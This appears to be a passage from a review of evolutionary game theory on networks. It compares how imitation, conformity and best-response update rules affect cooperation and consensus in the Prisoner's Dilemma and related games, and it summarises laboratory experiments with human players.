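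Blind copying stops changing the shares once every clique has the same mix of actions, and unconditional imitation has no further effect once every clique is unanimous. Both conditions are met together only at consensus, so Vilone and colleagues conclude that any mixture of the two rules must end there.

That conclusion depends partly on chance, because the two effects can also cancel out. With q = ½ and α = ½, for example, the equations have a fixed point where action A has a 7/8 share in half of the cliques and a 1/8 share in the rest. In a finite clique, though, a chance run of blind copying can overturn the majority, which shifts the population's average and makes the next clique easier to overturn. Once everyone plays the same action, blind copying changes nothing, so the population stays at consensus.

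The same equations show how long consensus takes when q is close to 1. In the average over all cliques, the effect of blind copying drops out, because the cliques above the average balance those below it. Only the term for unconditional imitation remains, and it carries the factor 1 − q. Blind copying meanwhile makes the cliques alike, so the action with an overall majority earns more in every one of them. If A is in the minority, its share follows

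dρ/dt = −(1 − q)ρ

and the time to consensus is proportional to 1/(1 − q). A population in which one revision in a hundred involves a comparison of earnings takes ten times as long as one in which every tenth revision does. The simulations came close to this: the time grew as 1/(1 − q) to the power 0.95.

### The same mixture in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Social imitation versus strategic choice, or consensus versus cooperation*, Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) kept the mixture but changed the game. They placed 3,000 agents on two random networks, averaging 8.48 and 5.14 neighbours per agent, and on a scale-free network averaging 5.14. The payoffs were R = 1, S = 0 and T = 1.4. They varied the mutual-defection payoff P from 0 to 0.5 and q strictly between 0 and 1, and averaged most results over 1,000 runs.

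A higher P makes cooperation harder to sustain because defectors earn more from one another. Suppose everyone has eight neighbours. A cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns 6, whatever P is. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.2 + 5P, which is 4.45 at P = 0.05 and 6.7 at P = 0.5. An agent that imitates the top earner would copy the cooperator in the first case and the defector in the second.

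Unconditional imitation alone usually leads to full defection on random networks. Cooperation prevails only when P is close to 0, and it does better when agents have fewer neighbours. With blind copying added, the population ends up in one of three ways:

- Full cooperation is common when P is small and q is not too high.
- Full defection takes over as P rises.
- Lasting disagreement, in which cooperators and defectors coexist and agents keep changing sides, occurs when P is small and q is high.

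For most values of P and q, the population reaches consensus. An average cooperation level of 60% in that range therefore means that everyone cooperated at the end of 60% of the runs and everyone defected at the end of the other 40%.

Full cooperation is not an equilibrium, since any agent surrounded by cooperators would earn 40% more by defecting. It lasts in the model because copying cannot bring defection back once no defectors remain. A network is also necessary, because in a well-mixed population the same mixture always ends in full defection.

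The kind of network mattered less. Reducing the number of neighbours widened the range of payoffs at which cooperation survived. At the same average number of neighbours, the scale-free network had a slightly larger range of cooperation than the random one, and a smaller range of lasting disagreement. Vilone and colleagues conclude that the shape of the network has little influence, but they tested the Prisoner's Dilemma only on sparse networks with randomly placed links, not on grids, where compact clusters can form.

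### Populations that never settle

Lasting disagreement did not occur in the coordination game. According to Vilone and colleagues, it arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma because comparing earnings turns cooperators into defectors only slowly when P is small. Some cooperators therefore remain, and agents who copy blindly continue to copy them.

To find out whether the disagreement was permanent or just slow to end, they ran populations of different sizes at P = 0.05. They measured the time until fewer than 7% of links were active. It grew exponentially with the number of agents N:

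| Network | q | Time grows as | Extra agents that double the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | exp(0.0032N) | about 220 |
| Scale-free | 0.7 | exp(0.0038N) | about 180 |

By these estimates, going from 1,000 to 3,000 agents on the random network multiplies the time to reach agreement by about 600, though the uncertainty in the estimated rate allows a factor between 120 and 3,000. A large population in this state will in practice never agree. Under blind copying alone the time would only triple, and in the coordination game it would hardly change.

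More blind copying can either prevent consensus or restore it. On the scale-free network with a small P, the population reached consensus at q = 0.1, stayed divided at q = 0.7 and reached consensus again at q = 0.95. On the random network, it was still divided at q = 0.95. With a larger P, every population reached consensus, and active links decayed as they did in the coordination game, as a power law in time when q was low and exponentially when q was high. When q is close to 1, the population at first behaves as though payoffs did not matter, and the rare payoff comparisons determine the outcome only after a long delay.

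### A small gain from noise at the borders

At P = 0.05, a little blind copying slightly increased the final level of cooperation on both kinds of network. As the probability of blind copying, q, rose further, cooperation fell, and Vilone and colleagues expect it to approach zero as q approaches 1. But at exactly q = 1, payoffs have no effect and average cooperation stays at its starting level. Even occasional payoff comparisons eventually eliminate cooperation, though this takes longer when they are rarer.

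The rise at low q depends on where blind copying can change a player's strategy. Because it acts only across active links, physicists would call it noise at the interface. In a solid ten-by-ten block of cooperators on a grid where everyone has eight neighbours, the 64 cooperators in the interior have only cooperating neighbours, so blind copying can change only the 36 on the edge.

Changes at the edge can help cooperators, as *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* showed for a mixture of unconditional and proportional imitation. The second rule in that mixture was also a form of imitation, although Vilone and colleagues describe the paper as adding random changes of action. The paper also reports a variant with blind copying, and cooperation rose there too, as long as agents seldom copied blindly.

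The study also found how far such noise can shift the balance on a grid with eight neighbours, where R = 1 and P = 0. Under unconditional imitation alone, a straight border advances into the defectors' territory only if

T − S < 5/3

At S = −0.7 this would require T to be below 0.97, so the border never advances in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A small share of proportional imitation makes the border uneven, and the condition becomes

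2T − S < 3

Cooperators can now win when T is below 1.15. An advance needs two chance changes close together, so advances start at a rate proportional to the square of the share of revisions that use the second rule. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% makes advances a hundred times rarer. Once T exceeds 4/3, uneven borders can also set off an invasion by defectors, so even a little noise does not always help cooperation.

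Unlike blind copying, random error can produce a defector among cooperators whose neighbours all cooperate. It is as likely to turn a cooperator in the middle of the block as one on the edge. In a population of cooperators with eight neighbours each, and with T = 1.4, a single accidental defector earns 11.2, while its neighbours earn 7 and nobody else earns more than 8. The next neighbour that compares earnings will defect as well.

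Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, calculated what random error costs under the death-birth rule. In their model an agent that is about to copy a neighbour picks an action at random instead with probability u. The errors keep bringing back both actions, so the population never settles, and selection favours cooperation if cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run. For large networks with four neighbours per agent, their formulas give these thresholds for b/c in the donation game:

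| Error rate u | Random network | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| 10% | 4.82 | 5.59 |

Errors break up the clusters that cooperation depends on. The grid has more clustering to break up because lineages of copied actions meet more often there, so neighbours are more likely to have copied their action from a common source.

### The gain depends on the payoff rule

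Vilone and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, replacing unconditional imitation with either proportional imitation or what they call the Moran rule, which is the death-birth rule with fitness equal to payoff.

| Rule mixed with blind copying | How runs end | Effect of more blind copying on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | consensus, or lasting disagreement at small P and high q | slight rise at small P, then a fall |
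| Proportional imitation | consensus, on cooperation in at most 15% of runs | rapid fall |
| Moran rule | consensus, on either action with nearly equal probability | little change or a slight rise, then a slow fall |

Lasting disagreement no longer occurred under either new rule, and the number of active links always decayed exponentially. The mutual-defection payoff made little difference. The paper's abstract says cooperation still increases in some cases when these rules replace unconditional imitation. But in the simulations, blind copying increased cooperation only under the Moran rule, and slightly at best. Under proportional imitation, it made cooperation rarer.

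Clusters of cooperators benefit most if agents see the top earner and always copy it, as they do under unconditional imitation. Under proportional imitation, an agent looks at only one random neighbour, so it often misses the top earner. Under the Moran rule, an agent considers all its neighbours but only mildly favours the top earner. In the five-agent example, where the neighbours earned 4, 3, 2 and 2.9, the agent would copy the top earner 34% of the time under the Moran rule, compared with 25% under blind copying.

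This explains why outcomes under the Moran rule were close to chance. Vilone and colleagues also found a slight bias towards defection, as the weak-selection condition for general payoffs predicts. With k = 8.48 and P = 0.1, the side of the inequality favouring cooperation is 9.5 and the other side is 11.4. The comparison is rough because the condition assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours and that payoffs have little influence.

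Another way of combining imitation and payoffs also gave a modest gain. Turalska and West (2014), in *Imitation versus payoff*, gave each of 400 agents on a grid both an action in the game and a separate opinion. In each round, agents first copied the action of their top-earning neighbour. Cooperators then tended to adopt their neighbours' opinions, while defectors tended to oppose them. Finally, agents whose opinion differed from the average around them changed their action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying the top earner alone left between 5% and 10% of agents cooperating. The link to opinions raised that share, but it stayed low and the population did not reach consensus. For a narrow range of payoffs outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, the link reduced cooperation. Because agents in this model copy opinions, not actions, without regard to payoffs, it offers only indirect support for the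 effect of blind copying.

### Weak selection: a first-order calculation

A short, unpublished first-order calculation shows the effect of blind copying under the death-birth rule with weak selection. It keeps terms proportional to the selection strength δ and drops smaller ones.

Let π̄ be the average payoff of an agent's k neighbours. When δ is small, an agent that uses the death-birth rule copies neighbour j with probability

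(1/k) × (1 + δ(πⱼ − π̄))

An agent that copies blindly does so with probability 1/k. If it copies blindly with probability q and otherwise uses the death-birth rule, the overall probability is

(1/k) × (1 + (1 − q)δ(πⱼ − π̄))

This is the death-birth rule with (1 − q)δ in place of δ. In the five-agent example with δ = 0.01, the agent copies the top earner among its four neighbours with probability 25.26% under the death-birth rule alone. At q = ½ the probability is 25.13%, the same as under the death-birth rule with δ = 0.005.

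Mixing in blind copying thus weakens selection without changing its direction. If selection without blind copying raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of 100 from 1% to 1.2%, then at q = 0.75 it raises the chance to only 1.05%. The threshold for b/c is the ratio at which selection has no effect, and multiplying that zero effect by 1 − q leaves it at zero. The condition b/c > k therefore still applies on large networks for any q below 1, as does the exact threshold for a finite population. At q = 1, the threshold has no meaning because payoffs have no influence.

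Pairwise comparison gives a similar result. Blind copying multiplies the strength of selection by (1 − q)/(1 + q), because an agent that copies blindly always adopts its neighbour's action, while one that compares payoffs does so only about half the time. Selection still disfavours cooperation at every b/c, but less strongly.

Wang and colleagues obtained a closely related result by varying how many neighbours an agent consults. If agents ignore their own earnings, the threshold is the same for any number above one. By their equations, consulting s of k neighbours multiplies the effect of selection by

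(s − 1)k / (s(k − 1))

For an agent that consults two of its five neighbours, the factor is 0.625. To first order, the agent behaves like one that consults all five but copies blindly 37.5% of the time.

They also simulated 100 agents with five neighbours each, in which 20 agents consulted one neighbour, 20 consulted two, and so on up to five. Those who consulted only one neighbour always copied it blindly. The threshold was the same as when everyone consulted three neighbours. Under weak selection, the threshold doesn't seem to depend on whether blind copying is spread across all agents or confined to some who always do it. But when agents also considered their own earnings, unequal numbers of consulted neighbours generally made it harder for cooperation to take over.

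Mathematicians had already used the connection between the two rules to make the theory more rigorous. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) treats the death-birth rule under weak selection as a slightly disturbed voter model and approximates the chance of a takeover from the undisturbed one. *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (2011) uses the same approach to prove, for infinite, regularly repeating networks, the b/c > k rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues had derived only by approximation. Extra blind copying makes the disturbance smaller without changing its form. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) extends the theory to games played in groups, varying how many groups an agent samples and how many peers it consults in each. It also includes a case in which payoffs don't affect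 the outcome.

The calculation does not fully describe the Moran simulations, in which selection was not weak. If selection favours defection, weakening it should bring the result closer to blind copying alone, where the share of cooperators stays, on average, at its starting level. Vilone and colleagues instead saw cooperation decline gradually at higher q.

It does not apply to unconditional imitation, because that rule has no selection strength to reduce. An agent always copies the top earner, whether the lead is 0.01 or 10. Blind copying dilutes the effect of payoffs here too, but it also creates arrangements of cooperators and defectors that unconditional imitation would never produce by itself, and the next comparison of earnings can amplify them. The borders between clusters can freeze under unconditional imitation, and a few blind copies may be enough to set them moving again. Under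 weak selection, the borders are uneven even without extra blind copying, because nearly every update is already random.

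## Theory: majority-following, best response and populations with several rules

Blind copying makes the borders between cooperators and defectors uneven, while conformity, or following the local majority, straightens them. A cooperator that sticks out into the defectors' territory has mostly defecting neighbours, so it switches to defection if it conforms. Likewise, a conforming defector that sticks out into a cluster of cooperators switches to cooperation.

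### Why straight borders can help

Szolnoki and Perc put agents on a square grid with four neighbours each and made a fixed share of them permanent conformists. The rest used pairwise comparison. Without conformists, cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma reached 64% at T = 1 and died out above T = 1.037. With enough conformists, cooperators dominated up to about T = 1.5.

In this game a straight border favours cooperators. Each cooperator on it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns T. On an uneven border, some defectors touch two or three cooperators and earn 2T or 3T. The straight border's advantage depends on the payoffs and the grid. In the harsher eight-neighbour game of *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, a defector on a straight border earned 3.3 and the cooperator opposite only 2.9, which is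 why uneven borders helped cooperators there.

Conformists have no preference for cooperation, so the agents that compare payoffs decide which way the border moves. Suppose the outermost row of cooperators stops halfway along the border and leaves a step. The last cooperator in the row and the first defector beyond it each have two neighbours of either kind. A conformist in either place switches with probability one half, and the step wanders at random. A payoff-driven defector at the step earns 2T and can copy a cooperator that earns 3. A payoff-driven cooperator there earns 2 and can copy a defector that earns 2T. Cooperators gain ground if the first move is likelier than the second:

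2T − 3 < 2 − 2T, or T < 1.25

This estimate assumes that payoff-driven agents are rare and counts only these moves, so it is lower than the 1.5 in the simulations. But it explains why the outcome changes rather abruptly from cooperation to defection as T rises. Conformists also helped in the donation game, where clusters alone can sustain almost no cooperation on this grid.

### When the starting majority decides

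If everyone conforms, payoffs have no influence. Starting from an even split, Szolnoki and Perc's grid then ended in full cooperation or full defection with equal probability. Average cooperation across runs rises as conformists are added, then drops back to 50% when everyone conforms.

Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, worked out how the starting share matters when every agent mixes the two motives. At each update an agent conforms with a fixed probability a and otherwise uses proportional imitation. In a large well-mixed population playing the weak game, cooperation always dies out unless

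a > (T − 1) / (2T − 1)

Above that value, cooperation takes over if enough agents cooperate at the start. At T = 1.2 the critical value is 14%. With a at 30%, more than 62% of the population must cooperate initially, and with a at 50%, more than 55%. The required share approaches one half as conformity grows but never falls below it, so in a well-mixed population conformity can only preserve a cooperative majority that already exists.

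Cooperation does worse when the population is split into payoff-driven agents and conformists. In a well-mixed population, the payoff-driven agents in Szolnoki and Perc's model always end up defecting, and if they are the majority, the conformists defect too. If 80% of agents are conformists, the conformists settle on cooperation or defection with equal odds, so cooperation averages 40%.

Peña and colleagues found that, on a ring where each agent plays its eight nearest neighbours, conformity helped cooperators even when they started in the minority, because it helped them form clusters. The outcome depended much more on the starting share of cooperators in scale-free networks, where raising it from 45% to 55% could turn full defection into full cooperation.

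### Hubs that follow their neighbours

Much of the cooperation in scale-free networks depends on hubs that earn a lot and rarely copy anyone. Peña and colleagues followed the largest hub in a network with an average of eight neighbours, at T = 1.35. In the case without conformity, the hub began as a defector. Its neighbours copied it or other defectors until only about 30% of them cooperated. This lowered the hub's earnings, and it copied a cooperator. After that, its neighbours' cooperation kept its earnings high.

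When conformity made up one update in ten, a hub that began as a cooperator fared worse. Defectors usually gain ground in the first rounds, before clusters have formed. Around the hundredth round, most of the hub's neighbours were defecting, so the hub conformed by defecting too, and cooperation around it soon vanished. When conformity made up at least a fifth of updates, these networks did no better than rings. Conformity helped at every T only on sparser networks, where nodes averaged four neighbours, and only when it made up less than 30% of updates.

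Part of this harm comes from comparing total payoffs. Szolnoki and Perc found that when agents on scale-free networks did this, conformists had little effect on cooperation or slightly reduced it. When agents compared average payoffs instead, conformists increased cooperation, much as they did on the grid.

Under either way of counting, cooperation depends on which agents conform. In *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, Szolnoki and Perc (2016) chose the conformists by their number of neighbours. Cooperation was highest when agents with few neighbours conformed, lower when the conformists were chosen at random, and lowest when hubs, the agents with many neighbours, conformed. The result also held on a grid where every agent has the same number of neighbours but a few are much more likely to be copied. A leader that responds to payoffs can abandon a losing action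 and its followers can copy the change, but a conformist leader waits for its followers to change first.

### Agents that weigh payoff and conformity differently

In these models an agent either conforms or compares payoffs at any given update. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026), each agent combines the two at every update, using its own fixed weighting. The agents play a public goods game, the group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent belongs to one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. Cooperators contribute 1 to every group they belong to, the pot is multiplied by a factor r, and all members share it equally. On a ring where each agent has four neighbours, groups have five members, so at r = 4 a contribution of 1 returns only 0.8 to the contributor, who would earn more by defecting.

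An agent looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability

w × (payoff advantage of the neighbour, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + (1 − w) × (share of the neighbourhood that uses the neighbour's action)

The neighbourhood includes the agent itself. The second term has no threshold, so an agent can still switch to the minority strategy in its neighbourhood, though less often than under blind copying. If w is 0, a cooperator with one defector among its four neighbours switches 5% of the time, compared with 25% under blind copying.

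Manfredi and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents on three kinds of network, drawing the weights so that w averaged 91%, 50% or 9%. They averaged 300 runs per setting.

| Network | Payoffs only | With conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | at r = 4, cooperators dominate but isolated defectors survive | full cooperation at r = 4, even with w averaging 91% |
| Small-world (a ring with 5% of its links rewired at random) | mostly defection at r = 3, mostly cooperation at r = 4 | average cooperation hardly changes |
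| Scale-free | full cooperation from r = 4 | at w averaging 50%, less cooperation until r = 5; at 9%, about half of runs cooperate from r = 3 upwards |

Conformity eliminates the isolated defectors on the ring. At r = 4 a lone defector among cooperators earns 16 and no cooperator can earn more than 15, so an agent that only compares payoffs never stops defecting there, but an agent that gives any weight to its neighbours' actions eventually does. On scale-free networks, every run with conformity ended with all agents cooperating or all defecting. When conformity was strong, r had little effect on the outcome, and some runs reached full cooperation even at r = 2 or below, where payoff comparison alone always led to defection.

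### Own-payoff choice beside imitation

Best responders always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a cluster of cooperators can't get them to cooperate. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, tested best response on lattices and on random, small-world and scale-free networks, starting with half the agents cooperating. The type of network made almost no difference.

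*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (2026) points out that no defector gains by switching to cooperation alone, but two neighbouring defectors may gain by switching together. In the donation game, each of the two then loses c for each of its k neighbours and receives b from its partner. Both gain if b/c > k, which is also the condition for cooperation under the death-birth rule in large networks. Ordinary best responders never switch together in this way because each assumes that the others will stay as they are.

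Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, shows how quickly best responders break up cooperation. The game is a snowdrift game, in which a lone cooperator still earns more than two defectors do, with a third option that pays a safe, fixed amount. In a simulation on a grid that began with everyone cooperating, agents with four cooperating neighbours started to defect almost at once. As defectors accumulated, others chose the safe option. If b is the benefit, c each player's share of the cost when both cooperate and s the cost of the safe option, cooperation could return when roughly

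b/c > (2k − 1)/(k − 1) and s/c > (2k − 1)/k

With four neighbours the thresholds are 2.33 and 1.75, and with eight they are 2.14 and 1.88. With fewer neighbours, cooperation can therefore compete with a cheaper safe option but needs a larger benefit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the initial collapse would be the same, but best responders would never return to cooperation.

Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, combined two update rules in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. A fixed share of 10,000 agents on a square grid used the logit rule, a noisy form of best response, and the others used pairwise comparison, a copying rule. When the temptation payoff T was between about 0.8 and 1.04, mixed populations cooperated less than populations using either rule alone. Only the part of that range above T = 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but on a triangular grid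 the same drop in cooperation extended to T = 1.25. It also appeared near T = 1 on random and scale-free networks.

The payoffs explain why a few logit agents reduce cooperation so much. At T = 1.04, a logit agent inside a cluster of cooperators would earn 4.16 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. At the noise level Amaral and Javarone used, it defects 83% of the time. An imitator next to this defector has only three cooperating neighbours left and earns 3, so it almost certainly copies the defector if it compares payoffs with it. Defection can then spread through the cluster. At T = 1, the number of defecting imitators peaked when a fifth of the population used the logit rule.

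A population of only logit agents sustains some cooperation, and above T = 1.04 it sustains more than any mixture does. This is partly because, in the weak game, an agent whose neighbours all defect earns 0 whatever it does, so the logit rule picks its action at random and keeps producing scattered cooperators. If S is well below zero, cooperating among defectors earns less than defecting, and this source of cooperation disappears. Amaral and Javarone found that mixing the rules made little difference in that range of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

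Agents that learn from their own rewards can also do worse than imitators. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) and *GRPO-GCC* (2025) compare populations that each use a single rule in a spatial public goods game. At r = 4, Q-learning settled at about 41% cooperation without visible clusters, while pairwise comparison stayed below 60%. At r = 4.4, pairwise comparison sustained high but incomplete cooperation, while Q-learning produced a mixture of cooperation and defection. The more elaborate learning algorithms named in both titles ended in defection unless the designers added a reward for cooperation. Results for Q-learning also depend on its settings. Zheng and colleagues describe a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which different learning rates and weights on future rewards lead to high cooperation, low cooperation or none.

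### When the rules themselves compete

Agents may also copy how a successful neighbour makes decisions. In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) gave each agent on a grid an action and a rule, either pairwise comparison or noisy best response. Both could spread from agents that earned more. They left out the Prisoner's Dilemma because it ended in full defection, after which neither rule has an advantage.

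In the snowdrift game, best response took over for most payoffs. Its users settled into a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors, which suits a game where the best reply is the opposite of a neighbour's action. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, imitation usually won and produced full cooperation. Best-responding defectors at the border first adopted imitation, because imitating defectors near the cooperators earned more, and then copied the cooperators. Deducting 0.02 from the payoff for each update by imitation could let all four combinations of action and rule survive, with each losing ground to another.

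Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, studied well-mixed populations in which some agents copy the top earner and others choose by their own payoffs. A finite population of this kind can fluctuate forever, but Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that the fluctuations shrink to zero as the population grows. The result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it assumes that each agent's better action depends on how many others use it.

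### Agents with individual mixes

Wang and colleagues' 2023 formula describes an agent by the weight it gives its own fitness (θ) and the number of neighbours it consults (s). *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) lets both vary between agents. Agents play the donation game for average payoffs under weak selection.

If all N agents have k neighbours and share the same θ and s, Wang's equation for the critical benefit-to-cost ratio becomes

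(b/c)* = (2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)h(N − 2)) / ((1 − θ)h(N/k − 2) − 2θ), where h = (s − 1)k / (s(k − 1))

For 100 agents with five neighbours each, this gives:

| Weight on own fitness, θ | Consults 2 neighbours | Consults all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 28.0 | 18.5 |

Selection never favours cooperation when agents consult only one neighbour and give their own fitness any weight, however large the benefit. Raising θ gives more weight to direct comparisons between neighbours, which cooperators lose, as they do under pairwise comparison, while consulting more neighbours shifts weight to competition among the candidates for copying, which cooperators can win, as they can under the death-birth rule. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* reports a similar pattern in group games, where rules that use more varied information favour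 cooperation more.

On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Wang found little or no gain from varying the rules. On scale-free networks, the critical ratio fell when hubs consulted more neighbours than other agents did. It also fell when hubs gave their own fitness more weight, provided the average weight was not too low. Under the worst allocations of rules, there could be no critical ratio at all, because no benefit was large enough to favour cooperation. Wang describes the improvement as reversing the way irregular networks suppress cooperation. That suppression is specific to models with weak selection and average payoffs.

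In an example with two small stars joined by a link between outer agents, raising the hubs' θ first made cooperation harder and then easier. At high values, the hubs could promote cooperation more than if they ignored their own fitness. This differs from the table, where a higher θ always hurts cooperation, because the table raises θ for all agents together.

θ can also depend on an agent's action. If cooperators give their own fitness more weight than defectors do, selection favours cooperation almost regardless of the payoffs, because this in effect assumes that cooperators are more stubborn. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, a cooperator keeps its action about 30% of the time without considering a neighbour's, and a defector about 20%. That difference is far larger than any that weak selection can produce.

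Wang also looked for the pattern in a network of 464,853 GitHub developers, counting contributions to other people's projects as cooperation. Wang estimated a hub's θ from how consistently it behaved across projects and how often it rejected outsiders' contributions, and its s from how many collaborators' work it had starred or reviewed that day. The average cooperation rate around hubs was 0.327 when θ and s were both low and 0.544 when both were high. After controlling for activity and number of collaborators, only θ was still clearly linked to cooperation. The data are consistent with the model but don't test its update rule, because they contain no payoffs and don't show who copied whom.

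### Effects that recur

Majority-following helps cooperation on grids and rings in three models, each of which defines it differently and one of which uses a different game. Its harm on scale-free networks is less general, appearing when agents add up their payoffs and largely disappearing when they average them. Hubs that are easily swayed by their neighbours hurt cooperation in all four models that vary the hubs' behaviour or expose them to conformity, whether payoffs are added or averaged. In Wang's model, though, a moderately independent hub can be worse for cooperation than one that ignores its own results.

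Own-payoff choosers damage clusters across networks, but the evidence for this in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from one model and a narrow range of payoffs. The findings that conformity has a neutral effect on small-world networks and that stubborn cooperators have an advantage each come from a single study. The table also includes Vilone and colleagues' mixture for comparison.

| Rule mixture | Game | Network | Effect on cooperation | Effect on consensus |
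|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilone and colleagues: blind copying and unconditional imitation | Prisoner's Dilemma | random, scale-free | slight gain at low q, then loss | usual, but not at small P and high q |
| Szolnoki and Perc: conformists beside pairwise comparison | weak Prisoner's Dilemma, donation game | grid; scale-free with average payoffs | large gain, unless nearly all conform | either action wins if all conform |
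| Peña and colleagues: conformity and proportional imitation | weak Prisoner's Dilemma | ring | gain | more common |
| The same | the same | scale-free, total payoffs | mostly loss at higher T | fast, on either action |
| Manfredi and colleagues: individual weights on payoff and conformity | public goods game | ring; small-world; scale-free | gain; almost none; loss at moderate r | more common on all three |
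| Amaral and Javarone: logit rule beside pairwise comparison | weak Prisoner's Dilemma | grids, random, scale-free | loss near T = 1 | logit agents keep reviving cooperation |
| Danku and colleagues: competing rules | snowdrift; stag hunt | grid | best response usually wins; imitation usually wins and spreads cooperation | checkerboard; usually full agreement |
| Wang: individual θ and s | donation game | scale-free | gain if hubs consult more and θ is high enough | always reached in the end |

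## What people do in network experiments

When people play the game on a laboratory network, researchers record every action and payoff. They can then compare the level of cooperation with the models' predictions and check whether the players' choices follow an update rule. Most of these experiments compare a game with fixed neighbours to one where the neighbours change every round. Clusters of cooperators can persist only if the neighbours stay the same, so network reciprocity should produce more cooperation when neighbours are fixed.

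### Cooperation with fixed and changing neighbours

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2007, Kirchkamp and Nagel had some people play on circles and others in groups. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) report in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that cooperation in the experiment stayed below the level theory had predicted.

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid with joined edges, so that everyone had four neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other 10. The payoffs in euros were R = 0.30, S = 0, T = 0.40 and P = 0.10, equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3. About 70% of players cooperated in the first round under both conditions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant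 difference between the conditions, and no stable clusters formed.

A group of 16 leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a 13-by-13 grid with eight neighbours each, to match Nowak and May's simulations as closely as they could. A player earned 7 cents from mutual cooperation, 10 from defecting against a cooperator and nothing from a neighbour who defected. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with changing neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation fell from above 50% to roughly 20% in about 25 rounds of the first phase, stayed around 20% in the second, then restarted at 32% in the third and fell again. When Grujić and colleagues simulated unconditional imitation on the same grid with the same payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, never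 near the level in the experiment.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), had 1,229 players. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* describes them as final-year pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation followed nearly the same curve on both networks, dropping quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then drifting down to around 30%. Players with many neighbours cooperated about as often as players with few, although the network had too few hubs for a precise comparison.

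This result counts against the theory that hubs sustain cooperation, but the experiment left out part of the theory's mechanism. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, whereas agents in the models compare total payoffs, which makes hubs stand out.

In both Spanish experiments, the same people played with fixed neighbours before they played with changing ones, so their low cooperation with changing neighbours may partly reflect what they had already learned. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, and they still found no benefit from fixed neighbours.

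### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues looked for a rule that depends only on actions. They sorted each decision by whether the player had cooperated in the previous round and how many of the neighbours had. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last phase of the experiment, their chance of doing so was above 50% if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation, where the "mood" is the player's own last action.

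To check that players were responding to their neighbours, the researchers randomly reassigned the players' positions on the grid in the data a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of actions intact. The link between players' actions and their neighbours' cooperation disappeared. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, and it passed the same kind of test with a million reshufflings.

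Reshuffling doesn't test the effect of mood, because each player's actions stay in order. A population of stubborn cooperators and stubborn defectors would also show a large gap between decisions that follow cooperation and decisions that follow defection. Grujić and colleagues did find such people, whom they defined as those who took the same action more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did:

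| Type of player | First fixed phase | Second fixed phase |
|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperates | 3 | 9 |
| Always or mostly defects | 41 | 69 |
| Moody conditional cooperator | 125 | 91 |

The moody pattern remained when they analysed the last group separately. They then simulated a population with these numbers of each type. The simulated players cooperated 28% of the time with the first set and 23% with the second. The simulation also reproduced the spread of earnings, which a model with identical players did not. All types earned about the same on average, so players had little reason to change type.

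A player's own last action can matter much more than the neighbours' actions. In a regression on their later experiment, Grujić and Lenaerts found that having just cooperated raised a player's chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour added less than 3. The neighbour effect is small partly because it averages over players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected, and neighbours can have opposite effects on the two groups.

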